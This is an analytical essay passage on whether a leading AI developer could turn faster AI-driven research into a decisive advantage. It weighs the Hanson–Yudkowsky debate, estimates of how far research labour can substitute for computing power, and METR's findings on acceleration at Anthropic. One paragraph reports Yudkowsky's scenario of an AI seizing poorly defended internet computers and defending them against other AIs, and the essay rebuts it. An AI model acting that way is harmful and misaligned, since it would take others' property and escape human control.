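Cortés depended on a larger society for ships, gunpowder, horses and reinforcements, even after he defeated the Aztecs. The Spanish crown took control of the new colony and in 1535 appointed a viceroy to govern it, and Cortés spent his last years trying to win back influence at court. The advantage that let him overthrow an empire was not large enough for him to defy the king whose subjects supplied him.

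### Many parties trading improvements

Hanson's main reply to Yudkowsky is that progress usually comes from many people who each make small improvements and then trade or copy them. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with video conferencing and linked text. This was close to a real UberTool, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thinks that even seeing modern software on a trip to the future would not have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of users and builders.

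Progress in AI algorithms may also require many small insights. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of the company's language models by about 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 improvements of that size. A large community could find them by working on different parts of the problem, but so could thousands of copies of one model. Engelbart's failure therefore does not settle the question, because his tools helped people work faster, whereas an AI system can supply the additional workers.

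*The AI-Foom Debate* also contains Hanson's list of conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. Leads are smaller when competitors buy parts from each other, share standards and learn one another's secrets. They are larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins help a competitor win again. Hanson thinks that information leaked more easily during the spread of farming and industry than in earlier transitions, and that this kept their benefits from going to a single winner.

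He also points out that with more competitors, the best one is further above the average but closer to the runner-up. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten competitors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and 0.54 above the second best. With a hundred competitors, the best is on average 2.51 above the mean but only 0.36 above the second best. A company can therefore far outperform the average worker or firm without being close to a decisive advantage, which depends on its lead over its strongest rivals. If the distribution has a heavy enough tail, however, the gap between the top two can grow as competitors join.

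AI companies try to stop their information from leaking. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. This secrecy would make little sense unless Anthropic had useful knowledge that its rivals lacked and could use to catch up.

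*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds a condition that the argument for a runaway lead often leaves out, which is that self-improvement must be the fastest route to better AI. If a system can improve itself by 10% a month while the rest of the industry together improves AI by 15% a month, the system would fall behind if it worked alone. It would do better to sell its discoveries and buy other people's.

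### Whether a lead in AI research can compound

In 2025 Amodei wrote that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This does not follow from growth alone. If two companies' models both double in capability every six months and one company is six months ahead, its model will always be twice as capable as its rival's.

The result changes if each doubling makes the next one faster. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes six months, its second takes three, and each later one half as long as the one before. After 11¼ months, the leader will have doubled its capability four times, while a company six months behind on the same path will not have finished its first doubling. The lead, at most twofold in the first six months, will have grown to more than eightfold. Whether AI research can speed up like this depends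 largely on what it needs besides intelligence.

Research on AI requires mental work, which AI can increasingly supply, and computing power for experiments. If good ideas can replace experiments, a company with more capable AI can speed up its research with the chips it already has. If they can't, its AI researchers will have to wait for experimental results. The outcome depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is above or below 1.

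Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate of

θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, which combines labour with computing power, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

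Once AI can do all the research labour, better algorithms allow a company to run more AI researchers on the same hardware. Progress then becomes explosive under different conditions:

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Condition for explosive progress | Result if φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Explosive, because the sum is 1.2 |
| Exactly 1, with a weight of 0.55 on labour | φ + 0.55λ > 1 | Not explosive, because the sum is 0.885 |
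| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Not explosive |

Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that φ exceeds 1, since progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. An explosion on fixed hardware would therefore be unlikely if the elasticity were below 1, and possible above 1 only if the returns to research were high enough.

The elasticity estimate comes from how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies readily replace one input with another, they should buy much more of whichever gets cheaper. The estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes on this measure. At that value, when wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee.

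Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A result from a tiny model may not hold for a large one, so a company may need to test its ideas on models almost as large as its best. These experiments became more expensive as the best models grew. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

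The two estimates differ because they use different prices. In both, wages fell as a share of spending. The first uses the price of raw computing power, which was falling, so companies appear to have replaced labour with something cheaper. The second uses the price of an experiment on a large model, which was rising faster than wages, so companies appear to have paid more for something they could not do without. The same spending therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models.

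The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They did not know how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

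The elasticity may also change as AI improves. In a forum comment, Whitfill suggests that if the elasticity fell below 1 over time, progress could accelerate rapidly for a while and then fizzle out. The leader could still achieve a decisive advantage if it gained a great deal before the acceleration ended.

#### Evidence from Anthropic

Researchers have since looked for acceleration directly. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that the company had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes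 other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was. Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration a few weeks earlier, and no other company has had a comparable outside assessment yet.

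Cotra (2026) worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster research labour must be if overall progress has doubled. Better models come from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the algorithms accelerate, they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

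Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty gives a range of about four to nine times as much. She raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easier ideas first. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

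The result is sensitive to the weight given to labour. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. If those shares reflect how much each input matters, labour has a weight of about 0.41, and making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires about nine times as much labour. With equal weights, it requires about six times as much.

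Cotra says that a tenfold increase is more like giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside than giving them nine assistants. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people, because people have to coordinate and wait for each other. If she is right, no crowd of workers could have replaced the AI systems in this case. But the gain comes from many copies working with a company's existing researchers and chips, so it does not show that one system alone is superior to the crowd.

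Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI contributed less to the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it, but companies also use computing power to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that including these extra chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

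He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI triples effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its research computing, progress becomes three times as fast. AI may still be the reason the company bought the extra chips, so the two causes are hard to separate. The distinction matters for decisive advantage, however, because a company that needs more chips to keep accelerating needs suppliers and investors to keep cooperating.

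#### Algorithms and chips

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

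These statements are compatible if companies use most of their computing power for discovering algorithms and serving customers, and relatively little for the final training run. They also make it harder to infer from the size of training runs whether chips are a bottleneck, because a company can train an excellent model with a modest amount of computing power after using far more to learn how.

Some algorithms also work better at a larger scale, so past progress may overstate what a company could achieve on fixed hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) measures the returns to research as r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In simple models, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

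In one of Davidson's invented examples, a company's new algorithms seem to need about 3.3 times less computing power than its old ones, but the reduction would be only 2.5 times if both were run with last year's smaller amount of computing power. The growth rate would then be about a quarter lower, which would reduce an estimated r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson expects the real distortion to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs grow little in that time. He asks companies to publish the data needed to check this.

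Other obstacles remain even if chips are not a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that training a new generation of AI can take months, though it considers workarounds plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. A system that runs excellent experiments on unimportant questions would speed up research less than its skill suggests.

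### What a leader depends on

An isolated system would find it much harder to build on a lead. In Tadepalli's formula, cutting research computing to 1% of its former level slows progress to about 13% of its former rate. The system would need roughly 43 times as much effective labour to make up the loss, and that labour would also need chips. Yudkowsky suggested in the debate that an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. That would give it resources without willing partners, but the owners could disconnect the machines once they noticed, and scattered computers are a poor substitute for a data centre built to train AI.

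An embedded system has much better prospects, just as migrants earn far more where equipment and institutions are better. Its owner can use its earnings to buy chips, hire specialists and pay for electricity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Buying computing power on that scale requires the cooperation of chip makers, power companies, investors and customers, any of whom could stop cooperating.

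The owner also has to decide what to sell. UberTool planned to keep its best tools secret, but a company that does this gives up revenue it could spend on chips. If it sells access to everyone, its customers, some of them rivals, become more productive too. AI companies can compromise by selling one model while using a stronger one internally. This preserves part of the lead until competitors can build something similar.

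Computing budgets show how hard it would be for one company to outgrow all its rivals combined. By one estimate (You), Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a company started with a tenth of its rivals' combined budget and grew fourfold a year while they grew threefold, it would need eight years to catch up. By then its spending would have grown more than 65,000-fold. If it had started at Anthropic's current level of spending, it would be spending about 20 times the output of the world economy. Growing faster in this way can't make a lead in spending decisive, so the leader would have to get far more out of each chip than its rivals do.

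That kind of lead depends on knowledge, which is easier to lose than a factory. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Many companies and governments could afford that if they knew the right methods. backslashN (2026) worries in a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that monitoring large computing clusters may therefore no longer be enough to slow the spread of advanced AI. A commenter notes in reply that Kaplan's figure covers most of the released Claude models, so the strongest may have needed more.

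Rivals with similar systems would also accelerate. If every company's progress doubled in speed and the leader stayed three months ahead, its advantage would be as large as a six-month lead used to be, even though its rivals would still reach its current level in three months. This larger advantage could matter a great deal in a conflict that a few months' progress could decide, such as a cyberattack. It would matter less where the leader had to build factories or win over voters before using it.

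Competitors can also agree to slow down. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One proposed measure of capability is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan considers it useful but incomplete, partly because it misses what models learn in those later stages. A company that secretly improved its later training could stay within a limit on loss while its lead continued to grow.
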